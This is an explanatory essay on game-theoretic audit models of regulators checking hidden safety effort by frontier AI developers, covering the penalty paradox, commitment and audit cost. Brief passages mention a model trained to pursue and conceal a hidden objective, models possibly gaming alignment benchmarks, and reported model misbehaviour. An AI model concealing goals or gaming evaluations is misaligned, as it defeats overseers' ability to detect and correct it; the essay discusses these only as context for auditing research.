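# Audit games between regulators and frontier AI developers when safety effort is hidden

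## What the regulator and the developer each choose and see

An audit game is a mathematical model in which one party owes costly work and the other can check on it only some of the time. In the AI version, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) owes a certain amount of safety work, and a regulator (the public body that sets or enforces this duty) decides how often and how closely to check. The model is used to predict how much of the safety work the developer will do when nobody can watch.

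Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. In its safety framework, a published document that sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks, the company promised to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to have specialists attack the model's safeguards before launch. Shortly before the release, the regulator receives a report stating that the company ran the tests and found the results acceptable. The report could read the same whether the testers had six weeks and all the computing power they wanted, or had four days and left out whatever was slow to set up.

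*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, but that outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies follow them. Within a company, senior managers, the board and staff on other projects may know little more than the public does about what the people who implement the framework actually do. Nearly all of the theory therefore simplifies by treating the developer as a single player, as if everyone in the company knew the same things.

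### Choices and payoffs

The developer chooses its compliance effort, *e*, which runs from 0 (none of the required safety work) to 1 (all of it). In the simplest models, *e* is either 0 or 1, so the developer either skips the work or does all of it. Skipping saves salaries and computing time, and it may bring the release forward by weeks while competitors are releasing too. The total value of these benefits is the gain from skipping, *g*. The probability that the developer skips is the violation rate, *q*.

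The regulator chooses *a*, the probability that the developer is audited in a given period. The auditor may be the regulator or a third party that acts for the regulator or is paid by the developer. Audits can miss violations, so *d* is the probability that an audit detects a violation when there is one. If a violation is discovered, the developer incurs a penalty, *F*, which includes fines, delay and lost reputation. Each audit costs the regulator *k*, and finding a violation is worth *r* to the regulator. Some of these quantities, especially *F*, depend partly on the law.

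With two choices on each side there are four possible outcomes.

| | Developer does the work | Developer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator audits** | Regulator: −*k*; developer: 0 | Regulator: *dr* − *k*; developer: *g* − *dF* |
| **Regulator does not audit** | Regulator: 0; developer: 0 | Regulator: 0; developer: *g* |

Neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own, so each compares expected payoffs. The developer's expected payoff is *g* − *adF* if it skips the safety work and zero if it does the work. The regulator's is *qdr* − *k* if it audits and zero if it doesn't.

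The table does not include the harm that an unsafe release does to the public. The catch value *r* is an imperfect proxy for the regulator's concern about that harm, because a regulator scores well in the table by catching many violations, even though the public would prefer that no violations occurred.

### Three things that may be hidden

The regulator may be unable to see whether the developer took a required step, how well the developer took it, or how risky the model is. Audits work differently for each of these, though people often call all three "safety".

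Effort, *e*, covers both whether someone ran the biological weapons test before the launch date and how well they ran it. Logs and approval emails usually show whether the test took place. But a tester who gives the model little time and clumsy instructions will get a reassuring result from a dangerous model, and the record will still show a completed test.

Riskiness is a property of the model, and it can be high even when the developer was careful, or low by luck when the developer was careless. Often the developer, like the regulator, does not know how risky the model is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those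 benchmarks. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is.

That worry matters for the game because *d* makes sense only where there is a definite violation to find. Homewood and colleagues usefully distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company does what it promised in its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out would be enough to keep the risk down. An auditor can give a firm answer about compliance without knowing anything about adequacy.

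### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The regulator learns from a published report which steps the developer claims to have taken, but much less about how well it carried them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test and seldom shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The regulator can read the developer's own conclusion about risk but has little evidence to check it against.

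Internal documents, such as process records and system documentation, are good evidence that a step took place, because a reviewer can use them to confirm that a control exists and trace what happened on a particular occasion. But Homewood and colleagues note that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere if they expect a reviewer to read their messages. Interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish, give a more accurate picture of how people work.

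A document review can also test a developer's argument. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read this argument along with non-public material from the company. It concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support the claim. This finding concerns the quality of the reasoning and doesn't establish whether the risk was high.

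The terms of access limit all such work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later report for METR, working solely from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Anthropic did make redactions in another case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's statement that those redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. A regulator that relies on the public version of a review may therefore see much less than the reviewer did.

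Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of how risky it is, and how much it reveals depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months prompting the model from outside and reading what the company gives them. They can find dangerous abilities that surface under standard tests, but they will miss those that take skill to draw out. They also cannot detect deliberate concealment or a gap between the company's documents and its actual practice. At the second level, auditors work for months, rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and read its decision records. This lets them catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, and so judge the quality of the company's effort, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

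The third level requires standing access to every system and decision, and would expose most concealment. The fourth is meant to withstand a company that exploits every opportunity to cheat. Neither was feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought then that the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if large investments began soon. They give cost estimates that they call very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, about $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for the third and fourth.

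A higher level raises both *d* and *k*. But *d* also depends on the kind of violation, so a model with a single detection probability describes only one kind at a time. The same audit may be nearly certain to detect a missing test report and have almost no chance of finding a training run that the company has kept secret.

Incident reports reach the regulator after something has gone wrong. They show that a risk was real and that the safeguards in place did not stop it. They are ambiguous evidence about effort, since a careful developer may have had bad luck. A quiet year is also weak evidence of care, because the developer may just have been lucky. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes a run of such incidents at OpenAI, which acknowledged that its models had misbehaved on several occasions around the time of a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

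The same article reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and wrote that the company was failing to achieve the level of care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Someone in Robinson's position can describe how well a company does its safety work, which outsiders find hardest to see. But his published criticism was mainly of the company's culture and pace. A regulator could not act on that as it could on a report that a particular test was never run, so a whistleblower who knew of a specific skipped step would be more useful to an auditor. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their own managers.

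### How the two sides reason about each other

The situation is a case of moral hazard, the problem that arises when one party's effort is hidden from the party that relies on it. For example, a driver with full theft insurance may stop locking the car. The developer is in a similar position because it keeps all the gain from skipping safety effort, while much of any resulting harm falls on other people.

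A player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other side is doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping safety work gains the developer $10 million, the penalty for being caught is $60 million, and an audit catches half of all violations. If the regulator audits one period in five, the expected penalty is $6 million, less than the gain, so the developer's best response is to skip the work. If the regulator audits every second period, the expected penalty rises to $15 million and the best response is to do the work.

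In a Nash equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. For example, when everyone in a country drives on the left, no single driver does better by switching to the right. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

A player uses a mixed strategy when it chooses at random with set probabilities, like a goalkeeper who is equally likely to dive left or right on each penalty kick. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why inspection tends to produce this behaviour. The inspector prefers to stay away if the inspectee obeys the law and to inspect if it does not. The inspectee prefers to obey if an inspection is coming and to violate otherwise. If either side settles on a certain choice, the other side's best response gives the first a reason to change it. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which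 both sides randomize and neither can gain by changing its own probabilities.

The regulator can escape that circle through commitment, which is a binding promise, made in advance and believed, to audit at a stated rate. For example, a tax office might announce that it will examine one return in ten, and then do so even after a year in which every return was honest. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit to his random schedule does better than one who cannot, even when both use the same schedule. The inspectee then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes violating. But the promise is hard to believe, because once everyone complies, each further audit looks like wasted money and the regulator is tempted to stop.

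### From arms control to AI

Mathematicians first worked out these ideas for arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND research institute, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, while the other side may tamper with what he samples. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), work up to 1968 concentrated on a test ban, then turned to accounting for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 1985 addressed problems raised by newer treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and von Stengel adds tax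 audits and fare evasion. In AI, Brundage and colleagues model their highest assurance level on the verification of arms control treaties.

AI researchers also use "auditing game" to mean something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it. Other teams then tried to find the objective. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The exercise measures how well auditors can find a hidden objective, so it is evidence about *d*. It doesn't show how a company behaves when it knows an audit may come, because it includes no regulator, penalty or decision about whether to audit.

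That behaviour can also change over time. A new competitor may suddenly raise *g*, or a budget cut may lower *a*. An equilibrium is stable if behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance, and a Nash equilibrium need not be stable. We therefore need to know under what conditions the developer keeps its hidden safety effort high, and whether that effort stays high after a shock.

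## The one-round audit game and the effect of higher fines

In the one-round game, the regulator and the developer each choose once, with the payoffs set out earlier. Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that the developer gains *g* = 20 by skipping the safety work and that the penalty is *F* = 100. An audit costs the regulator *k* = 2 and detects half of all violations (*d* = 0.5), and each violation caught is worth *r* = 40 to the regulator. If the regulator audits a developer that skipped the work, the expected penalty is 50 and the regulator's expected benefit is 20 before the cost of the audit, which gives the following payoffs.

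| | Developer does the work | Developer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator audits** | Regulator: −2; developer: 0 | Regulator: 18; developer: −30 |
| **Regulator does not audit** | Regulator: 0; developer: 0 | Regulator: 0; developer: 20 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because one player always gains by switching, in the cycle that von Stengel described. When the developer complies, the regulator saves 2 by not auditing. The developer then gains 20 by skipping the safety work, which makes an audit worth 18 to the regulator. Once the regulator audits, the developer avoids a loss of 30 by complying again.

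### Deriving the two probabilities

Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, uses what he calls the payoff-equating method to find the probability that each side assigns to each action. A player that randomizes between two actions must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise it would choose only the better one.

The developer is indifferent when its expected payoff from skipping equals the zero it gets for doing the work:

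*g* − *adF* = 0, so *a*\* = *g*/(*dF*) = 20/(0.5 × 100) = 0.4.

The regulator is indifferent when its expected payoff from an audit equals the zero it gets for staying away:

*qdr* − *k* = 0, so *q*\* = *k*/(*dr*) = 2/(0.5 × 40) = 0.1.

In equilibrium, the regulator audits in 40 percent of periods and the developer skips the work in 10 percent. If the regulator audited more often, the developer would always do the work, and if it audited less often, the developer would always skip it. Four in five violations go undetected, because the regulator audits only 40 percent of the time and its audits miss half of violations. Even so, the developer's expected payoff is zero, the same as if it always complied. The regulator's expected payoff is also zero, the same as if it never audited.

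Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The penalty *F* appears in the formula for the audit rate but not in the one for the violation rate. A higher penalty therefore lowers the audit rate without changing the violation rate, a result known as the penalty paradox.

| | Audit rate *a*\* | Violation rate *q*\* | Periods with an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8% |
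| Penalty doubled (*F* = 200) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Better detection (*d* = 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 5% |
| Larger gain from skipping (*g* = 30) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Cheaper audits (*k* = 1) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 4% |

Doubling the penalty halves the regulator's audit budget, but slightly more violations go undetected. Better detection reduces violations, because an audit that is more likely to detect a violation is worth making even when violations are rare. However, better audits usually cost more, and the violation rate *q*\* depends on *k*/*d*, the ratio of an audit's cost to its probability of detecting a violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit of a frontier developer costs roughly two to three times as much as a first-level one, so it would have to be more than two to three times as likely to detect a violation to lower *q*\*.

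### Violations that no audit rate deters

An audit rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula for *a*\* fails when *dF* is smaller than *g*. With a penalty of 30, a developer that is certain to be audited expects to pay 15 and still gains 5 by skipping the work. It therefore always skips the work, and the regulator always audits because it expects to gain 18 from each audit. Raising the penalty from 30 to 35 changes neither side's behavior. Once the penalty passes 40, the violation rate drops from 100 percent to 10 percent and stays there however high the penalty goes.

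Whether a penalty deters a violation also depends on how often audits detect it. With the original penalty of 100, audits deter only violations that they detect more than 20 percent of the time. If a careless test for dangerous abilities left so few traces that an audit exposed it one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to have any effect. For a secret training run that an audit finds one time in fifty, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. The regulator wouldn't look for such a run, because an audit that costs 2 would bring in only 0.8 on average, even if the developer were certainly guilty. The penalty paradox therefore applies only to violations that auditors find reasonably often, and penalties for the best-hidden violations may be too low.

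### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1989) turned the paradox into a challenge to deterrence policy. Tsebelis compared deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when police may be nearby. Weighing each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the better average works for the first decision, because rain is no more likely to fall when people go out. It doesn't work for the second, because police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't, so the driver's behaviour changes the probability used in the calculation. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating that probability as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

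Tsebelis was arguing against Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the chance and size of punishment, so higher penalties reduce crime. He accepted that drivers slow down at first when fines go up, but argued that the police then notice they are catching fewer people and cut back patrols until speeding returns to its old rate. He thought the same would happen with rewards for good behaviour. He also applied the argument to regulated industries, where he expected higher fines to leave firms' conduct unchanged in equilibrium. He repeated the conclusion in the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

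People still make the calculation that he criticized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an organisation that can save 100 million rupees by breaking data-protection rules. It risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, with a fixed 15 percent probability that a breach occurs and leads to a sanction. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, so the organisation complies, as it would at any probability above about 3 percent. Tsebelis would object that the probability is not fixed, because an enforcement body that finds everyone complying has less reason to keep looking. The book recognises that the outcome depends on how well the enforcement body is resourced, but doesn't consider whether that body would want to use its resources.

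As evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that studies had not rigorously confirmed a deterrent effect. This is weak support, because the review didn't show that penalties have no deterrent effect, and the studies may have been too poor to detect one.

His practical advice follows from the formula for *q*\*. A legislature that wants fewer violations should change the enforcer's payoffs, for instance by making audits cheaper or by rewarding catches. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two language models, one that writes code and one that checks it. In that game, the rate of bad answers also depends on the checker's payoffs, including what it loses by raising a false alarm. An algorithm kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, and coding hallucinations fell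 by 52 percent relative to the best baselines. A legislature has much less freedom to keep adjusting its regulator's rewards for catching violations.

### Which assumptions produce the result

The timing of the choices matters most. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed that the paradox disappears when the policy-maker moves first. In Rasmusen's textbook version, a tax authority announces the share of returns it will audit and must then carry out the audits even if everyone is honest. It picks the lowest share that makes honesty worthwhile, and nobody cheats. With a higher fine, it can get the same compliance from fewer audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves more generally that raising penalties can only help an auditor who sets the policy first.

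Tsebelis argued in 1989 that the order of moves makes no difference. He reasoned that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop offending and the police would want to cut back. But this assumes that the police are free to cut back, so the disagreement is about whether they can commit to a patrol rate. Whether an AI regulator can credibly commit to an audit rate depends on its budget and legal duties.

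The paradox holds even when the regulator values preventing violations as much as catching them. In Rasmusen's simultaneous tax game, the authority gains just as much from preventing cheating as from catching it, and the fine still has no effect on the cheating rate. When the choices are simultaneous, an audit cannot prevent anything, because the taxpayer has already decided. The fine does change the violation rate if it affects *r*, the regulator's value from a catch. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, rules out one such link by explicitly assuming that the enforcement agency receives no part of the fines. Suppose instead that *r* rises in proportion to the penalty, because the regulator keeps some of the money or because large fines build its reputation. In the running example, doubling *F* then raises *r* to 80 and halves the violation rate to 5 percent. But a regulator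 might instead dread imposing a penalty large enough to cripple a national champion, in which case a higher *F* would lower *r* and raise violations.

The result can still hold when payoffs are secret. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion in a model where neither side knows the other's payoffs. It also holds in the running example as long as *dF* exceeds every gain the developer might have. Now suppose that one developer in five gains 60 from skipping the safety work, that the others gain 20, and that the regulator can't tell them apart. At a penalty of 100, developers with the larger gain skip the work even if an audit is certain, so the violation rate is 20 percent and the regulator audits everyone. At a penalty of 200, an audit can deter these developers too, and the rate falls to 10 percent. A regulator that doesn't know how much a developer stands to gain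 from an early release therefore has some reason to favour high penalties.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's second objection was that even with simultaneous moves, the result needs a short list of distinct choices and small changes in payoffs. Franckx tested this in a model where a firm can choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in fines altered only the inspection rate, as Tsebelis had said, but large ones changed which levels the firm chose between. Suppose the developer can also do only part of the safety work, which gains it 12, carries a penalty of 40 and gives the regulator a catch value of 10. The developer then does only part of the work in 40 percent of periods and never skips all of it. Raising the penalty for partial work to 50 does not change this. Once that penalty passes 60, the developer stops doing partial work and skips everything in 10 percent of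 periods. Whether this makes the public safer depends on how much of the danger the partial work removed.

The derivation also assumes, as Franckx does, that only audits can reveal a violation. But employees leave and talk, and incidents expose skipped work. Suppose a violation has a 15 percent chance of coming out without an audit. At a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 15, which is not enough to deter. At 200 it is 30, and the developer does the work even if the regulator never audits. This kind of exposure is more like Tsebelis's rain than his police, because it doesn't become rarer when the regulator audits less. Where it is common, the ordinary view that higher penalties deter is correct.

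### A handful of developers and one regulator

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded in *Crime and Punishment* that whether Tsebelis's result holds depends on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. Frontier developers are linked through competition, since skipping a month of tests is worth more when rivals are about to release. They may also be linked by sharing a regulator with very few qualified staff. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) models this kind of link, with an inspector who must divide staff among the facilities of several countries.

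The paradox can fail when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose there are three developers with the payoffs of the running example, and the regulator's only team can carry out one audit per period. To deter all three, it would need to audit each of them 40 percent of the time, or 1.2 audits per period. The team falls only slightly short, but all three developers skip the safety work. If it concentrated on one developer, that developer would comply, and the team would do better to audit the other two, who are still violating. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which even the inspector's highest possible audit rate is too low to deter. Doubling the penalty reduces the requirement to 0.6 audits per period, which the team can meet, and the violation rate falls from 100 percent to 10 percent. The paradox assumes that the regulator can always buy another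 audit at the same cost, which is not true here. If audits become gradually more expensive as their number rises, a higher penalty also lowers violations, though less abruptly.

The meaning of a 10 percent violation rate is also unclear with so few players. Rasmusen points out that a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between its actions, so it has no reason to choose them with the exact probabilities the equilibrium requires. This hardly matters in a large population, where a tenth of taxpayers can always cheat while the rest never do, but five developers cannot be divided that way. Rasmusen also suggests reading the probability as the regulator's uncertainty about what sort of company it faces. This works for a single developer, but the regulator's estimate has to be right.

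The regulator would have few cases to learn from. In the running example, the chance that it catches a given developer in a given period is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 percent. With five developers and four periods a year, it would make one catch every two and a half years on average. A tax office can see within a season that cheating has fallen, but an AI regulator would need years to collect enough cases, and by then the gain from skipping and the quality of audits would probably have changed.

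Tsebelis's mechanism requires that the enforcer notices violations have become rarer and reduces enforcement. Even in large populations, researchers dispute whether this adjustment settles at the equilibrium, and Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, find that it circles around the equilibrium instead. With five developers, the regulator might take years to notice a drop in violations, and higher penalties could keep deterring violations for that long, though Tsebelis considered this deterrence a short-run effect. But a budget office that expected the higher penalties to work might cut audits immediately.

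## Partial effort, imperfect audits and audits promised in advance

The one-round game allows only full effort or none, and every audit costs the regulator the same. In practice a developer can do part of the work, and audits may become more expensive as the regulator does more of them.

### Effort as a matter of degree

Suppose effort *e* can take any value from 0 to 1 and costs the developer 20*e*² million dollars. Full effort still costs $20 million, as in the running example, but the cost rises faster as effort increases, so the first tenth of the work costs $0.2 million and the last tenth costs $3.8 million. The developer fails an audit with probability *d*(1 − *e*), which falls from one half at no effort to zero at full effort.

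The developer picks the effort that minimizes its effort cost plus its expected penalty:

20*e*² + *ad*(1 − *e*)*F*

A small increase in effort raises the first term at a rate of 40*e* and lowers the second at a rate of *adF*. The developer stops where these rates are equal, which gives

*e*\* = *adF*/40,

or full effort if the formula exceeds 1. With *d* = 0.5 and *F* = 100, effort is 1.25 times the audit rate. An audit rate of 0.4, which was the tipping point in the yes-or-no game, now gets only half of the work done, and full effort needs a rate of 0.8.

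The requirement doubles because the developer can now skip part of the work. When it could only do all of the work or none, it weighed the expected penalty against the total cost, which is 20. Now it can also skip just the last piece, so it weighs the penalty against the cost of that piece, which is 40 per unit of effort. A company that would never skip its tests altogether may still cut the last week of them.

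False alarms further raise the required audit rate. Suppose an audit wrongly faults a fully compliant developer one time in ten and faults a wholly negligent developer half the time. Full effort then reduces the chance of failing an audit by 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the regulator must audit in every period to get full effort. The compliant developer also expects to lose 10 million per period to mistaken findings.

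### Why higher penalties work again

Now let the regulator choose too. Suppose that auditing at rate *a* costs it 10*a*², because qualified auditors are scarce and each further audit is harder to staff. With a catch value of 40, its expected payoff is 20*a*(1 − *e*) − 10*a*², which is highest at *a* = 1 − *e*. The more work it expects the developer to have done, the less it audits. Combining this with the developer's formula gives

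*a*\* = 80/(80 + *F*) and *e*\* = *F*/(80 + *F*).

The table compares this with a regulator that can buy any number of audits at a constant cost of 2.

| Penalty | Audit rate, rising cost | Effort, rising cost | Audit rate, constant cost | Effort, constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

With constant cost, the penalty paradox returns in full. The regulator is willing to vary its audit rate only when the expected catch is worth exactly 2, which happens when the developer leaves out a tenth of the work. If the developer did any more, the regulator would stop auditing. Effort therefore stays at 0.9 whatever the penalty. With rising cost, each audit the regulator drops lowers the marginal cost of the rest, so it keeps auditing for a smaller expected catch. A higher penalty still leads it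 to audit less, but not by enough to cancel the penalty's whole effect on effort.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to a real developer or regulator. Effort is higher in the constant-cost columns only because audits there are much cheaper. The direction of the effect holds more generally. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) shows that when marginal enforcement costs rise with the amount of enforcement, a higher sanction reduces both violations and enforcement, and it notes that this contradicts Tsebelis. When enforcement costs are linear, the level of violation depends on the cost of enforcement and the harm it can prevent, but does not depend on the sanction. The enforcer in the paper gains by limiting harm, so the result does not require a regulator that values catching violations for its own sake. A regulator with a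 handful of specialists is surely closer to the rising-cost case, so there is reason to expect penalties on frontier developers to have some effect.

### Safety work that audits cannot reach

In the cases so far, an audit could in principle detect any missing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They started from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so they thought a flat salary would serve pupils better.

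With two tasks, only one of them measurable, and no measurement error, their formula for the best bonus rate on the measurable task reduces to

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂*x*.

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measurable task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the other task, and *x* is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If *x* is large enough, the best bonus is zero or even negative, even though the measurable task is useful.

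A frontier developer's hardest work to measure includes looking for unlisted dangers and following up strange results when no rule requires it. Suppose that the developer would put half a unit of effort into this open-ended work without audits, and that each unit of auditable work reduces it by half a unit. If audits raise auditable effort from 0 to 1 unit, the open-ended work stops. The model is still safer if a unit of open-ended work adds less than twice as much safety as a unit of auditable work. If it adds three times as much, total safety falls by a third.

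Audits can displace open-ended safety work only if the developer would do some of it unprompted. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, up to the point where it becomes unpleasant. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. The two kinds of work may also help each other, for example when equipment built for a required test makes open-ended exploration easier. In that case, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the measurable task deserves a stronger incentive, because doing it also encourages the other work.

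They also offer remedies other than weaker incentives. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise keep a separate team and budget for open-ended research, so that managers preparing for an audit cannot divert its staff or money. An employer can also encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it. A compulsory minimum interval between training and release might encourage safety work this way, since cutting exploration short would no longer bring the release forward.

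### What a promised audit rate buys

So far the regulator has chosen its audit rate without committing to it in advance. Suppose instead that, in the yes-or-no game, it promises to audit 41 percent of the time and the developer believes it. The expected penalty for skipping the work is then 20.5, which exceeds the gain of 20, so the developer always complies. The audits cost about $0.8 million per period. Without the promise, the regulator spends almost the same amount, but the developer skips the work in one period out of ten, so the public's expected loss per period is a tenth of the harm that skipped work causes. If that harm is $1 billion, the promise is worth about $100 million per period.

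The promised rate has to be slightly above 0.4, because at exactly 0.4 the developer is indifferent and may skip the work anyway. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which assumes that agents break ties against the auditor, proves that some games have no best policy, because the auditor can get as close as it likes to the best outcome but never reach it. In practice the regulator needs a wider margin, because it does not know the developer's gain exactly. If the true gain is 21, the threshold is 0.42, and a promised rate of 0.41 would not deter the developer from skipping the work.

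When effort comes in degrees, promising too low an audit rate does less damage. A regulator that promises 0.7 when it should have promised 0.8 still gets seven eighths of the work. But full effort is more expensive to secure. If auditing at rate *a* costs 10*a*² million per period, a rate of 0.8 costs 6.4 million, compared with about 2 million in the equilibrium without a promise. If harm falls in proportion to effort, paying for full effort is worthwhile once the harm from doing no safety work exceeds about 13 million, a low threshold for the risks that safety frameworks cover.

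Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir argue in their survey that this kind of leadership suits inspection especially well, because an inspector can announce a strategy and keep to it, while someone who plans to break the law cannot. Leshem and Tabbach explain why the enforcer gains from moving first. It can always announce the rate it would have chosen if both sides moved at the same time, so it cannot end up worse off. Normally it announces a higher rate, because it now takes into account that enforcement discourages violations. In one of their examples, commitment raises the probability of detection from 0.40 to 0.58 and lowers non-compliance from 0.73 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

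### Keeping the promise

If the promise works, the regulator will have spent about $33 million on audits after two years of quarterly periods with five developers and found no violations, so it will be tempted to stop. If the developers expect it to stop, the promise will fail to deter them even before the regulator breaks it.

A regulator can make its promise to audit more believable by spending the money early. Leshem and Tabbach give the examples of employment contracts that are costly to break and irreversible investments in detection equipment. Promising something that outsiders can count also helps. If a regulator with five developers to oversee announces a 45 percent chance of auditing each one every quarter but secretly uses 30 percent, it will average six audits a year instead of nine, and it can blame the difference on luck. If it promises nine audits a year, with the developers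 and quarters drawn by lot, it can't blame a shortfall on luck.

The number of audits does not show how well auditors did them or where they concentrated their effort. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) studied this problem for income tax in *Delegation as Commitment*. In their model, the government can commit to overall features of its audit policy but not to the details, because the public cannot verify how it spread the budget. A government that controls the details itself usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can match the full-commitment result by delegating the details to a manager under a simple incentive scheme based only on the overall figures.

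For frontier AI, that suggests an agency at some distance from ministers, whose funding depends on completing its audits and does not fall when they find nothing. How completion is measured would matter a great deal, because an agency paid for each completed audit can fill its quota with shallow ones. If shallow audits lower the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.3, an audit rate of 0.41 gives an expected penalty of only 12.3, and the developer skips the safety work while the agency reports that it met its target.

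Some regulators will be unable to commit to audits at all. Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997) derives the best contract for a buyer that cannot make such a commitment and whose supplier privately knows its production cost. The contract has to give the supplier a reason to comply and the buyer a reason to audit. Some false reporting remains, and the buyer audits more often than it would if it could commit. It also orders more from a supplier that reports high costs than it would if it knew the costs. These larger orders probably explain part of the extra auditing, because a supplier that overstates its costs is overpaid for every unit, so lying about a larger order is more profitable.

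Commitment therefore reduces auditing in Khalil's model and increases it in Leshem and Tabbach's. Khalil's buyer sets payments and quantities as well as the audit rate, while Leshem and Tabbach's enforcer controls only enforcement. An AI regulator is closer to the enforcer because it does not buy AI models or set their price, so making a believable promise about audits in advance would probably lead it to audit more.

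Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, also considered hidden effort, which is closer to the developer's situation. He found that when an employer cannot commit to monitoring, the best contract may pay the worker less after a good outcome than after a bad one. High pay after a bad outcome may give the employer a reason to investigate, because doing so could save it money.

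A mediator can also help a regulator that cannot commit to audits in advance. In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) proposes that the company report to a mediator, who then picks a contract at random. The regulator sees the contract but not the report. If it saw a report it fully trusted, it would have no reason to audit, so some uncertainty about the report helps keep audits worthwhile.

### Paying the inspector for catches

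Tsebelis's advice to reward enforcers for catching offenders works in the one-round game. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that stronger incentives for the inspector to enforce the law make violations more frequent. This result comes from assuming that the inspector moves first and so can take into account how people will respond to the inspection rate.

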